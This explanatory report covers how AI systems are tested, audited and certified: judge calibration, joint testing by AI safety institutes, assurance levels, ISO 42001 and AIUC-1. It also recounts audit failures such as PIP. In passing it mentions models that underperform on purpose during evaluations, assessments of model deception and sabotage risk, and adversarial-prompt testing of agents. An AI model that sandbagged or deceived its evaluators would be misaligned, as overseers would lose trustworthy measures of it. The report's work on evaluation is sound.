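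Calibration means comparing an instrument's readings with known values, so that its users can correct them. (In machine learning the word usually means something else, namely that events to which a model gives an 80 percent probability happen about 80 percent of the time.) In an AI evaluation the instrument is the laboratory's set-up, and the part that evaluators can most readily calibrate is the language model that marks answers, often called a judge. Suppose the judge accepts a share $a$ of the good answers and a share $b$ of the bad ones. If it accepts a share $q$ of all answers, the true share of good answers is

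$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

If a judge accepts every good answer and 40 percent of the bad ones, a chatbot that it scores at 94 percent has a corrected score of (0.94 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 90 percent. The correction is valid only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new answers as on the answers that people checked.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) treats the medical AI itself as an instrument that measures the patient's state, and argues that the concepts of metrology apply to it directly. This works for software that reports the width of the gap between lung and chest wall in millimetres, because the figure can be checked against a CT scan. It works less well for software that recommends a treatment, because a recommendation is not the value of a quantity.

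### Whether a fairness score can be traceable

Someone could accept all this for detection rates but still argue that a measurement of fairness can't be traceable, because the result depends on which definition of fairness somebody chose. On this view, no national institute could keep a standard of fairness. Suppose the X-ray software flags 90 percent of collapsed lungs and raises false alarms on 10 percent of other X-rays, for men and women alike. By one common definition, it treats them equally. But if 20 percent of the men's X-rays and 10 percent of the women's show a collapse, then 69 percent of the flags on men are right, compared with 50 percent of those on women. By another common definition, it therefore treats them unequally. As long as the software raises any false alarms and the rates of collapse differ, it can't satisfy both definitions.

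*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that measurements of hardware, such as the amount of computation, may fit within metrology, while measurements of behaviour, such as scheming, may have more in common with psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits.

Hospital laboratories check for liver damage by measuring the activity of an enzyme called ALT, or how fast it drives a certain chemical reaction. That speed depends on the temperature, the acidity and the amounts of other chemicals, so a blood sample has no single ALT activity until someone fixes those conditions. The international federation of clinical chemists has set them, including a temperature of 37 degrees Celsius, and manufacturers can now trace their tests to its procedure. Hazarian lists a measurement procedure among the things that can serve as a reference, so this is traceability in the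 full sense.

Chemists can also agree on a reference before they fully understand the quantity. Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, roughly the share of haemoglobin in the blood that has sugar attached. In 1996 an American programme began aligning laboratories' results with the method used in a large trial of diabetes treatment. Chemists later developed a more specific reference method, which gave lower numbers. Laboratories now use an equation to convert results between the two methods.

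Fairness measurements can therefore be traceable if the reference is allowed to depend on human choices. Laboratories could agree to measure the difference in detection rates between men and women, on a named dataset at a named threshold, and their figures would be comparable. But agreeing on a procedure doesn't show that the resulting figure matters. HbA1c mattered to doctors because the trial had linked its values to damage to patients' eyes, kidneys and nerves, and evidence of that kind is rare for AI benchmarks.

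### Checking laboratories against each other

In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same item, or matching items, under conditions they have agreed in advance. It becomes a proficiency test when an organiser judges each laboratory's result against criteria set beforehand. One common criterion is the $E_n$ score:

$$E_n = \frac{x_{\text{lab}} - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{U_{\text{lab}}^2 + U_{\text{ref}}^2}}$$

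Here $x_{\text{lab}}$ is the laboratory's result, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference value, and each $U$ is the corresponding uncertainty at about 95 percent confidence. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. A score outside that range means the stated uncertainties don't explain the difference.

An organiser could send ten laboratories the X-ray software and the same 500 X-rays. The software scores an image the same way every time, so any disagreement would come from how a laboratory ran the test, for example with the wrong threshold. If each laboratory instead collected its own X-rays of 500 collapsed lungs, the comparison would also test how it chose patients, but the results would also differ by chance. If the true detection rate were 94 percent, two laboratories that did everything right would still differ by more than two percentage points about 18 percent of the time.

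### Three institutes test one model

The closest AI equivalents to proficiency tests are the joint testing exercises run by the network founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They are comparisons rather than proficiency tests because there was no reference value against which to judge the results.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

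| Institute | GSM8K, percent correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

The margins for GSM8K match one standard error on its 1,319 questions, so doubling them gives roughly 95 percent uncertainties. If the American result is the reference, Singapore's first result has an $E_n$ score of about −3.3, a clear failure, and its corrected result scores about −0.1. The British result scores about −1, at the limit of acceptable agreement. Even this score understates the disagreement, because the three institutes used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain a difference between them.

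The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together to find out why their scores differed. They traced the gap to the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on the length of its reasoning. An outsider who saw only Singapore's first score would have concluded that the model was worse at mathematics than it is.

The gap of more than nine points on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions to the model, while the other two deliberately kept theirs basic. Neither approach was a mistake, but the American team measured roughly how well the model can do, rather than how well it does with little help. NAAIMES now recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way when they compare models, but standardise the instructions only as far as the purpose of the test requires.

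### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language judged them again.

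The judge and the people disagreed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. When people judged the answers, the two tested models' average shares of acceptable answers differed by 11.4 percentage points. Some disagreements cancel out in a total, but an error rate this high could still hide or exaggerate a real difference between models. In the most common type of disagreement, the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

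The same prompt did not always test the same thing either. The Canadian institute, which marked the Cantonese answers by Canadian rules, found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

For the cybersecurity tests in this exercise, the institutes agreed beforehand on their instructions to the model. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

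### Agents and their settings

The third exercise, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, covered agents. In one half, two models acted as agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, and others gave the agent a chance to leak sensitive information. The stronger model behaved safely in 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one in 14 to 35 percent.

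The judges disagreed with human markers more often than in the second exercise, at 15 to 36 percent for one judge and 23 to 41 percent for the other, although the tasks and models had also changed. The direction of the errors varied by language and kind of task. In Farsi, one judge was mostly too lenient about fraud but more often too strict about leaks. In Mandarin, both judges were stricter than people. A correction designed for one language or kind of task could therefore make scores for another less accurate. Human marks are also an imperfect reference, since markers disagreed over questions such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

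The other half of the exercise was more like a metrologist's study of what disturbs an instrument's readings. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles. They changed one setting at a time and gave the models ten attempts at each puzzle.

Most settings mattered less than the pilot would suggest. Changing the instructions or removing single tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, and doubling the limit on text from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments) solved almost no additional puzzles. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was the exception. On the easier set of puzzles, Model E's average score fell by about 39 percent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because its configuration also limited which words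 it could pick from, while Model E's did not. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models.) Laboratories that agree on a temperature but not on the settings that limit word choice may still be running different tests.

The choice of puzzles affected the results most. Model E solved about 68 percent of one set and 11 percent of the other, so "hacking ability" is far too loose a definition of what was measured. Some puzzles were also faulty. The instructions for one were to open encrypt.txt, but the file was named encrypt.py, and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every laboratory that used this puzzle would have the same error, so comparing their results would not reveal it.

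Singapore and South Korea have since tested how agents handle sensitive data in routine use (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). The network's guidance, however, covers only automated tests of models and leaves out agents, red-teaming and the interpretation of results. Members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

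### What national measurement institutes are building

The national institutes that maintain measurement standards, such as the kilogram, have begun to work on AI. On 29 January 2026, the UK government announced that its institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before tax for four years from April 2026. The Centre is to speed up the development of testing tools, research good practice with a focus on highly capable systems, help companies validate assurance products, and coordinate knowledge sharing. Its budget is small, at about £2.6 million a year, or 4 percent of what the UK's AI Security Institute receives.

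NPL scheduled the official launch of its Centre for AI Measurement for 10 November 2026. *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* describes work on defining what evaluators measure, quantifying uncertainty and producing evidence of how systems perform in practice, and the launch programme included a talk on measurement protocols. In *Getting the Measure of AI*, Hoffmann, who heads the Centre, sets out five principles from an expert meeting at NPL. One is to move from measuring models to measuring the real-world effects of whole systems. Such measurements would be more useful to a hospital, but they would make agreement between laboratories harder, because every hospital is a different test environment.

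The French testing laboratory LNE is also the country's national metrology institute. It belongs to INESIA, the French member of the international network, so France's government-led evaluation of AI already includes metrologists.

The American counterpart is NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmarks, for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, and warns that a model with internet access may look up the answers, as ExecutiveGov reports. The draft has already had some influence abroad, since NAAIMES built its own guidance on it.

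NIST also sells reference materials, such as steel alloys and peanut butter, with certified values that a laboratory can use to check its own measurements. NIST AI 800-2 is guidance on method, so a laboratory that follows it will document its work better but will still have no certified value to check its results against.

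## Inspection and audit: judging documents, code and practices

Even a well-calibrated test measures only how a product handled the cases it was given. The fetching code described earlier skipped X-ray files from portable machines because they lacked a label. A test catches this fault and shows how many patients it affects if the sample includes such files. An inspector who reads the code can find the line that skips unlabelled files even if no test has included one, but can't tell from the code how common those files are. An auditor examines how the manufacturer works, and might find that nobody counts the skipped files or reviews changes to this part of the program. That finding doesn't measure the fault in the current version, but it is a good reason to expect similar faults in the next one.

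Only a test can establish a detection rate. Inspection can show what the product contains and where its data came from, and an audit can show whether staff follow their procedures. Writers on AI often call any mixture of the three an audit, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose include a good deal of testing.

### ISO/IEC 17020 and professional judgement

ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for inspection bodies, as ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories. The current edition came out on 27 March 2026, and accredited bodies have three years to move to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. Inspection can take place at any stage of a product's life, including design. It normally requires professional judgement, especially when the requirement is general, according to the introduction that Certifico's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026) reproduces. A lift inspector, for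 example, needs far more judgement to decide whether a worn cable is safe until the next visit than to check whether the emergency telephone works.

No formula gives the uncertainty of such a decision, so the standard mainly controls who makes it. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from the Australian accreditation body, summarises the rules. An inspection body must work out what competence its inspectors need, including for professional judgement. Inspectors must know how people use the product, what defects can occur and how much those defects matter. New inspectors first work alongside a mentor. Later, competent colleagues observe each inspector's inspections unless other evidence shows that the inspector is still competent. The body must also have a sampling plan where sampling affects the result, and must check information from the client as far as the intended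 use of that information requires.

These rules make bad judgement less likely, but they don't ensure that two inspectors will agree. They also leave each body to decide what an inspector of AI products needs to know. For the X-ray software, that probably means radiology, machine learning and software engineering, and few people know all three.

The new edition also replaces three categories of independence with two, type A and type non-A. One body can be type A for some inspections and type non-A for others, so a hospital manager reading an inspection report needs to check which category applied to that inspection.

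### An inspection of the X-ray software

Suppose the manufacturer releases version 3.3, and a hospital group wants an inspection before it upgrades. An inspection body sends a radiologist and a software engineer to the manufacturer for three days. They first confirm that the program on the manufacturer's servers is identical to the one hospitals receive, so that they don't inspect the wrong one.

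The inspectors start with the data records. The manufacturer says it trained the model on 60,000 X-rays from four hospitals and tested it on 5,000 from a fifth. The inspectors compare patient ID numbers and find that 150 patients appear in both sets because they had moved from one hospital to another. The manufacturer's own test result is therefore probably a little too good.

Under the labelling procedure, two radiologists label each X-ray independently and a third settles any disagreement. Nobody can check 65,000 labels in three days, so the inspectors take a random sample. If a share $f$ of the records breaks the procedure, a sample of $n$ records will miss all of them with a probability of about $(1-f)^n$. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad record when 5 percent are bad, they need

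$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

or 59 records. If only 1 percent were bad, they would need 299. They open 59 records, and in 11 of them the second radiologist's label comes less than two seconds after the first radiologist's. The procedure doesn't define "independently", so the inspectors have to use their judgement. The radiologist on the team concludes that nobody reads a chest X-ray in two seconds, and that the second person was simply confirming the first person's answer.

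Of the 40 hospital complaints on file, 37 concern false alarms and 3 concern missed collapses. Hospitals notice misses much less often than false alarms, so the low count doesn't show that misses are rare.

According to the change log, the manufacturer responded to the complaints in version 3.3 by raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40, under the heading "fewer unnecessary alerts". The higher threshold also makes the software miss more collapses. The manufacturer's own procedure requires a new test of the detection rate after any change to the threshold, and the inspectors find no record of one. Because the requirement is detailed, they can conclude without professional judgement that the manufacturer did not meet it.

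Finally, the inspectors interview the engineer and the clinical lead separately. The engineer says the sales team wanted the change before a trade fair. The clinical lead's approval is in the log, but she says she signed it a week after the release, when she heard about the change.

The inspectors can report that version 3.3 went out without a required test, so the hospital group should not rely on the 93 percent that a laboratory measured for version 3.2. They can't say how many more collapsed lungs the new version misses, because that would take another test. Examining the late signature is close to auditing, because the signature concerns how the company works. An auditor would also examine other changes and products to find out whether this was a single lapse or a habit.

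### What each kind of access can rule out

The inspectors found all this because the manufacturer gave them access to its files. If they had only been able to submit X-rays and read the scores, they might have noticed that the software missed some collapses, but they would have learned nothing about the labels or the signature.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access to an AI system. The second includes the first, and the third includes the second. The table adds interviews with staff as a further source of information.

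| Access | What the assessor can use | What it can help rule out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | That a failure is common on the kinds of input tried | Rare failures, and failures on other inputs |
| Grey-box | Also part of the inner workings, such as a language model's written reasoning | That the model got its answers by an obvious shortcut | Anything the written reasoning leaves out |
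| White-box | Also the full internals, including the weights (the numbers that training sets) | That the company sells a different model, if the assessor can examine both | How the company trained the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, documents, and versions without safeguards | That the test questions were in the training data | Records that the company withheld or never made |
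| Staff | Interviews | That staff openly ignore the written procedures | A story that everyone has agreed to tell |

Model versions without safeguards are especially useful for safety tests. Evaluators can more easily tell whether a model can't explain how to make a poison or is only refusing if they test a version that developers have trained to help with everything. That version could still underperform on purpose, however.

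Outside evaluators rarely get this much access. As of January 2026, most evaluators of the leading models had the same access as any customer. The deeper pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of included access to some written reasoning, some versions without safeguards, a few internal documents and a single staff interview. Some developers also changed a model during an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless.

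Evaluators also have trouble getting information from companies other than the largest developers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists access to information as one of four barriers to the market for outside evaluation, along with quality, skills and innovation. According to the roadmap, companies hold information back because they worry about commercial secrets, put delivering the product first, or don't realise that their systems pose risks. Some also don't know what an evaluator needs, and fear that sharing too much will make their systems less secure. The government plans to have a consortium map what evaluators need for each type of service, as a basis for guidelines. This should help companies that are unsure what to share, but will do little about those that don't want to share anything. The government has said only that it will explore ways to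 put the guidelines into practice.

Other industries have ways to show secrets to outsiders. Before a merger, companies put sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated space where a separate team can study them without passing them to anyone who makes competitive decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, such as having auditors work at the developer's offices or on computers that the developer monitors. Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software from the non-profit OpenMined that protects both sides' secrets by running the evaluation inside a sealed-off part of a chip. So far this has worked only on small systems that are not in commercial use.

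Another method is to divide the audit so that no auditor learns everything. This protects secrets well, but auditors can miss problems that appear only when documents are read together. In the X-ray inspection, the complaint file and the change log each looked harmless separately, and the problem became clear only because the same people read both.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditors checked and how much they accepted without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading developers.

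| Level | Length and access | What the auditors take on trust | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some written reasoning and a few documents about one system | Most of what the company tells them | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal safety documents, interviews across several departments | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
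| 3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, checks on the computer hardware, unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

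The levels describe the auditors' effort, so a company can do badly at level 4 or well at level 1. A good result at level 1 covers very little. The auditors may find nothing wrong with a company's best-known model while its staff use a riskier version internally that the auditors don't know about. At level 2, auditors look at more of the company and repeat some of its tests, which should reveal carelessness and selective reporting. Neither level is designed to catch a company that lies, as Volkswagen did. Level 3 is the first that is, but nobody could provide it yet when the proposal came out.

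The scheme is useful mainly because it makes auditors state their assumptions. It is unclear whether a level 2 audit finds more than a level 1 audit, since the levels are based on analogies with other industries rather than trials.

Brundage and colleagues count a 2025 review by METR, the non-profit evaluator, among the first level 1 audits. METR examined the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit sabotage, including test results and descriptions of safeguards. METR has also read an unredacted version of a developer's safety document, which allowed it to tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In another case, OpenAI showed outside experts drafts of its own risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and they criticised the method and recommended changes.

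### What interviews add

Interviews are the least developed part of AI auditing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) describes a method meant to make interviews systematic, which the researchers tried on two real systems. They call it assurance because they associate audits with punishment after the fact, but most of it is an audit in ISO's terms.

The assessor first identifies who fills each of six roles, from the leaders who commissioned the system to the people it affects. A chart shows what each role is responsible for at each of seven stages, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring the finished system. The assessor interviews these people, collects data, code and documents, and gives each topic two grades, one for how the team worked and one for the result. Each grade is lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. In the final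 report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four verdicts, the first being that the assessor had too little access to judge.

In the first trial, the researchers interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a tool that labelled business documents. The firm had built the tool with little evidence that it would work, under pressure from managers who wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. It had hardly involved the intended users. One employee described the work as "building something that no one was asking for". In the second trial, the researchers held seven interviews about a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. One user of the system wanted to know how it affected people who needed housing, but had no way to find out.

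An accuracy test would have found none of this, which is the best argument for interviewing people. But the trials are weak evidence for the method. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documents, so they tested only the half of the method that concerns how people work, and nobody interviewed the people who needed housing. They were also testing their own design, which they had based partly on what they learned in the first trial. The firm had already abandoned the document tool, so everyone involved knew it had failed, and it is much easier to find the causes of a failure that has already happened.

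Six practitioners also gave their views after a ten-minute presentation. Most found the method sound and easy to learn. Some warned that assessors would reach different judgements from one another and that the resulting errors could be severe. One practitioner could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance, because its internal team would know the system and the business better.

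### Audits that passed dangerous food plants

In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, a private firm, visited the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, and rated it "superior". Within a year, salmonella in the company's products had made more than 700 people ill, and investigators linked nine deaths to the outbreak.

The company paid for the audit and knew when the auditor was coming. He had less than a day to check the whole plant. He was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts easily carry salmonella, and the audit did not require him to test for it. The company's own tests had found salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008, but it had shipped the products anyway. A better audit was possible, since Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to Blakely in 2002 and refused to buy from the plant.

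In 2011, an auditor similarly gave the packing plant at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100 a few days before its melons began to make people ill with listeria. Thirty-three people died. The auditor had noted that the plant washed its melons without disinfectant but judged it only against ordinary industry practice, so the score stayed high. These cases show which features of an audit let an obvious danger through. They are famous because the audits failed so badly, so they can't show how often auditors pass dangerous plants.

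Narrow scope probably did the most harm at Blakely. Nobody can see salmonella on a factory tour, even an unannounced one, but an auditor allowed to read the company's laboratory results could have found evidence of it. Audits of AI developers have the same weakness. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments that use non-public information concentrate on what models can do in a few areas, such as biology and hacking, and on whether they deceive people. As of January 2026, the group knew of no outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture. The developer also decides which of its own test results the assessors see.

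The shortage of time recurs too. Assessors of leading AI models seldom get more than a few weeks, and often only days.

AI audits are also nearly always announced, since they take place by invitation and the developer supplies the model. Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for level 4. A cheap partial substitute is for an auditor to open an ordinary customer account under another name, put the same questions to the public product and the version the developer supplied, and compare the answers. Level 2 includes a statistical check of this kind. It works only for models that the public can use, so it cannot cover those a developer keeps for its own staff.

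## Certification: what a certificate states and what it leaves out

When Jensen Farms scored 96 points out of 100, buyers had to work out for themselves what the missing four points meant. With a certificate, they don't have to, because a third party states that a named object fulfils named requirements. Buyers who trust the certifier can skip the evidence, but those who do often skip the small print too, so they may think the certificate covers more than it does.

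### The parts of a scheme

Suppose a certification body sets up a scheme for software like the X-ray product. It first sets requirements, for example that the software flags at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs, raises false alarms on at most 10 percent of other X-rays, and comes with instructions that name the patients it suits. A laboratory and an inspector evaluate version 3.2. Someone at the certification body then reviews their evidence and decides whether to certify. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, nobody who took part in the evaluation may review the evidence or make the decision.

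If the decision is favourable, the body issues a certificate and licenses the manufacturer to display a mark. During surveillance, it repeats some of the checks. If the software stops meeting the requirements, the body suspends or withdraws the certificate. Buyers rarely hear about withdrawals, but if certificates were never withdrawn, the mark would show only that the product had passed once.

A certification body can certify a product, a process, a management system or a person. A product certificate might cover version 3.2 of a software package. A process certificate might cover the procedure by which radiologists label X-rays. A management-system certificate covers the policies, responsibilities and routines through which a company runs part of its work, and a personal certificate states that an individual has shown a certain competence. A certified engineer at a company with a certified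 management system can still write bad software.

These distinctions apply even to a one-person company. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, a sole trader can have a management system certified, but the certificate is not evidence of the trader's own skill.

Certifiers of management systems must not let clients put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, because buyers would think the product itself was certified. For software, the nearest equivalent of packaging is the product's web page or login screen, where a reader can easily misunderstand "ISO 42001 certified" in the same way.

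### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* lists the standard's subjects as policy, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, such as data quality and human oversight. The organisation uses a document called a Statement of Applicability to explain which controls it applies. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* stresses that the standard concerns how an organisation manages AI, not the safety of any particular model.

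The audit has two stages, according to the certification body DQS. In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, according to Bright Defense's *How Can Companies Prepare For ISO 42001 Audits?*, they review evidence, take samples and interview people to check whether staff do what the documents describe. At the X-ray manufacturer they might ask who assessed the consequences of a missed collapse, then pick five changes from the log and check that the right person approved each one, which would give them a fair chance of finding the late signature on version 3.3.

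The certificate would name the manufacturer, the standard, the dates and a scope such as "development and supply of AI software for radiology". It would not include a detection rate. A rival whose software finds 70 percent of collapsed lungs could hold the same certificate if it had set itself a target of 65 percent, measured its results and acted on them. An auditor might well ask why the target was so low, but the standard sets no minimum detection rate.

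The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) made a broader version of this criticism. It found that early AI management standards specified how organisations should make decisions but not what those decisions should achieve, whether safety, efficiency or profit. It called for governments to set those goals.

The scope of a certificate can also be narrow. The AIQI Consortium confirms that a single department can count as the organisation, and that a new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational. A hospital could therefore buy from a company whose certificate covers a different department, or one whose certified procedures had rarely been used on real patients' X-rays.

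An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has some value, because buyers can't learn much about future versions of a product without an assessment of the organisation. A product scheme can also use the certificate as part of its evidence, so the product certifier doesn't have to audit the same procedures again.

### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The final draft, which ISO circulated that January, requires auditors to know the relevant AI techniques, laws and business sector. For the X-ray manufacturer, that means image recognition and healthcare. If no single auditor knows both, the certifier may assemble a team that does.

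The draft also bars certifiers from advising their clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They may point out a weakness during an audit but may not recommend a specific solution. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection".

Certifiers set the length of an audit by counting the people involved in the AI life cycle and then adjusting for other factors. Headcount helps estimate how many people to interview, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the product could do, since five engineers can supply software to 500 hospitals.

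Reliable figures on take-up are scarce, and those available count certifiers instead of certificates. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and 12 more were applying. A year later, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026). These numbers show that certifiers expect demand, but not how many companies have bought a certificate or how many applicants failed.

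### The PIP breast implants

Several hundred thousand women around the world received silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and in 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

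PIP had a certified quality system throughout this time. The certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, was PIP's notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to carry out legally required assessments. TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system and examined the design documents. Its staff visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone before the visits.

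Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that a look at the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also ruled that national law governs when a notified body that fails in its duties must compensate patients.

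National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In another PIP case in February 2020, it accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court to examine the facts further. In May 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

The argument for relying on a management-system certificate is that good procedures tend to produce good products. This fails when a company shows the auditor one set of procedures and uses another in the factory, as PIP did. The argument is much stronger for honest companies, but the Court's ruling shows that the law may require a certifier to check very little unless something looks wrong, and a competent fraud is designed to avoid suspicion. EU rules for medical devices now require unannounced audits at least once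 every five years, with tests on samples.

An AI company could commit a similar fraud with less effort by showing auditors the records of a large, well-tested model and serving customers a smaller one that costs less to run. To catch this, an assessor would have to compare the audited model with the one customers use.

A patient harmed by certified AI should not count on the certifier's insurance. The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or a similar arrangement, but ISO adds in a note that "this is not product liability". The insurance covers damage from organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001.

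### Certificates for AI systems and agents

Providers of some newer schemes say they certify the AI product itself. One such scheme is TRUSTED AI, offered in Austria by TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the Johannes Kepler University in Linz, a software research centre in Hagenberg and the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the venture, describes an assessment of technical performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use. The assessment focuses on whether a system demonstrably has the quality needed for its defined use, which is what the hospital manager wants to know.

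The release describes a gap analysis, followed by technical inspections and then a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA. It mentions "numerous projects" but doesn't give the number of certificates, the pass marks or the period of validity. A venture that helps companies prepare for a certificate issued by one of its owners also needs to clearly separate finding gaps from advising on how to close them.

AIUC-1 is a scheme for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance for agents. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and safety. Sensiba, which audits against the scheme, says that an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts (inputs written to make it misbehave). BSI's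 *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the audit of policies, processes and operational controls. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside parties must also test the agent for harmful and out-of-scope answers at least every three months.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | TRUSTED AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | How an organisation manages AI | An AI system in a defined use | The agents that the vendor puts forward |
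| Requirements | Clauses on management, plus a selection from 38 controls | Performance, robustness, reliability, secure development, data protection, responsible use | More than 50 controls, with quarterly updates |
| Tests of the product by outsiders | None | Technical inspections and performance measures | Thousands of adversarial prompts |
| Renewal | Surveillance at least yearly, new audit after three years | Not given in the 2026 release | New audit after 12 months, tests at least every three |

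An agent can pass a serious test of several thousand prompts and still fail in use. If it withstands 3,000 randomly chosen attacks, its true failure rate on attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent that faces 20,000 such attacks a month would fail about 20 times. Real attackers may succeed more often, because they don't choose attacks at random and they keep using whatever works.

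Zeltser, a security executive, raises two further problems in an independent review, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools and data flows to include. A vendor with five agents can have the most harmless one certified. Documents alone can also satisfy some of the safety and society requirements, so a buyer has to look up what the testers did in those areas.

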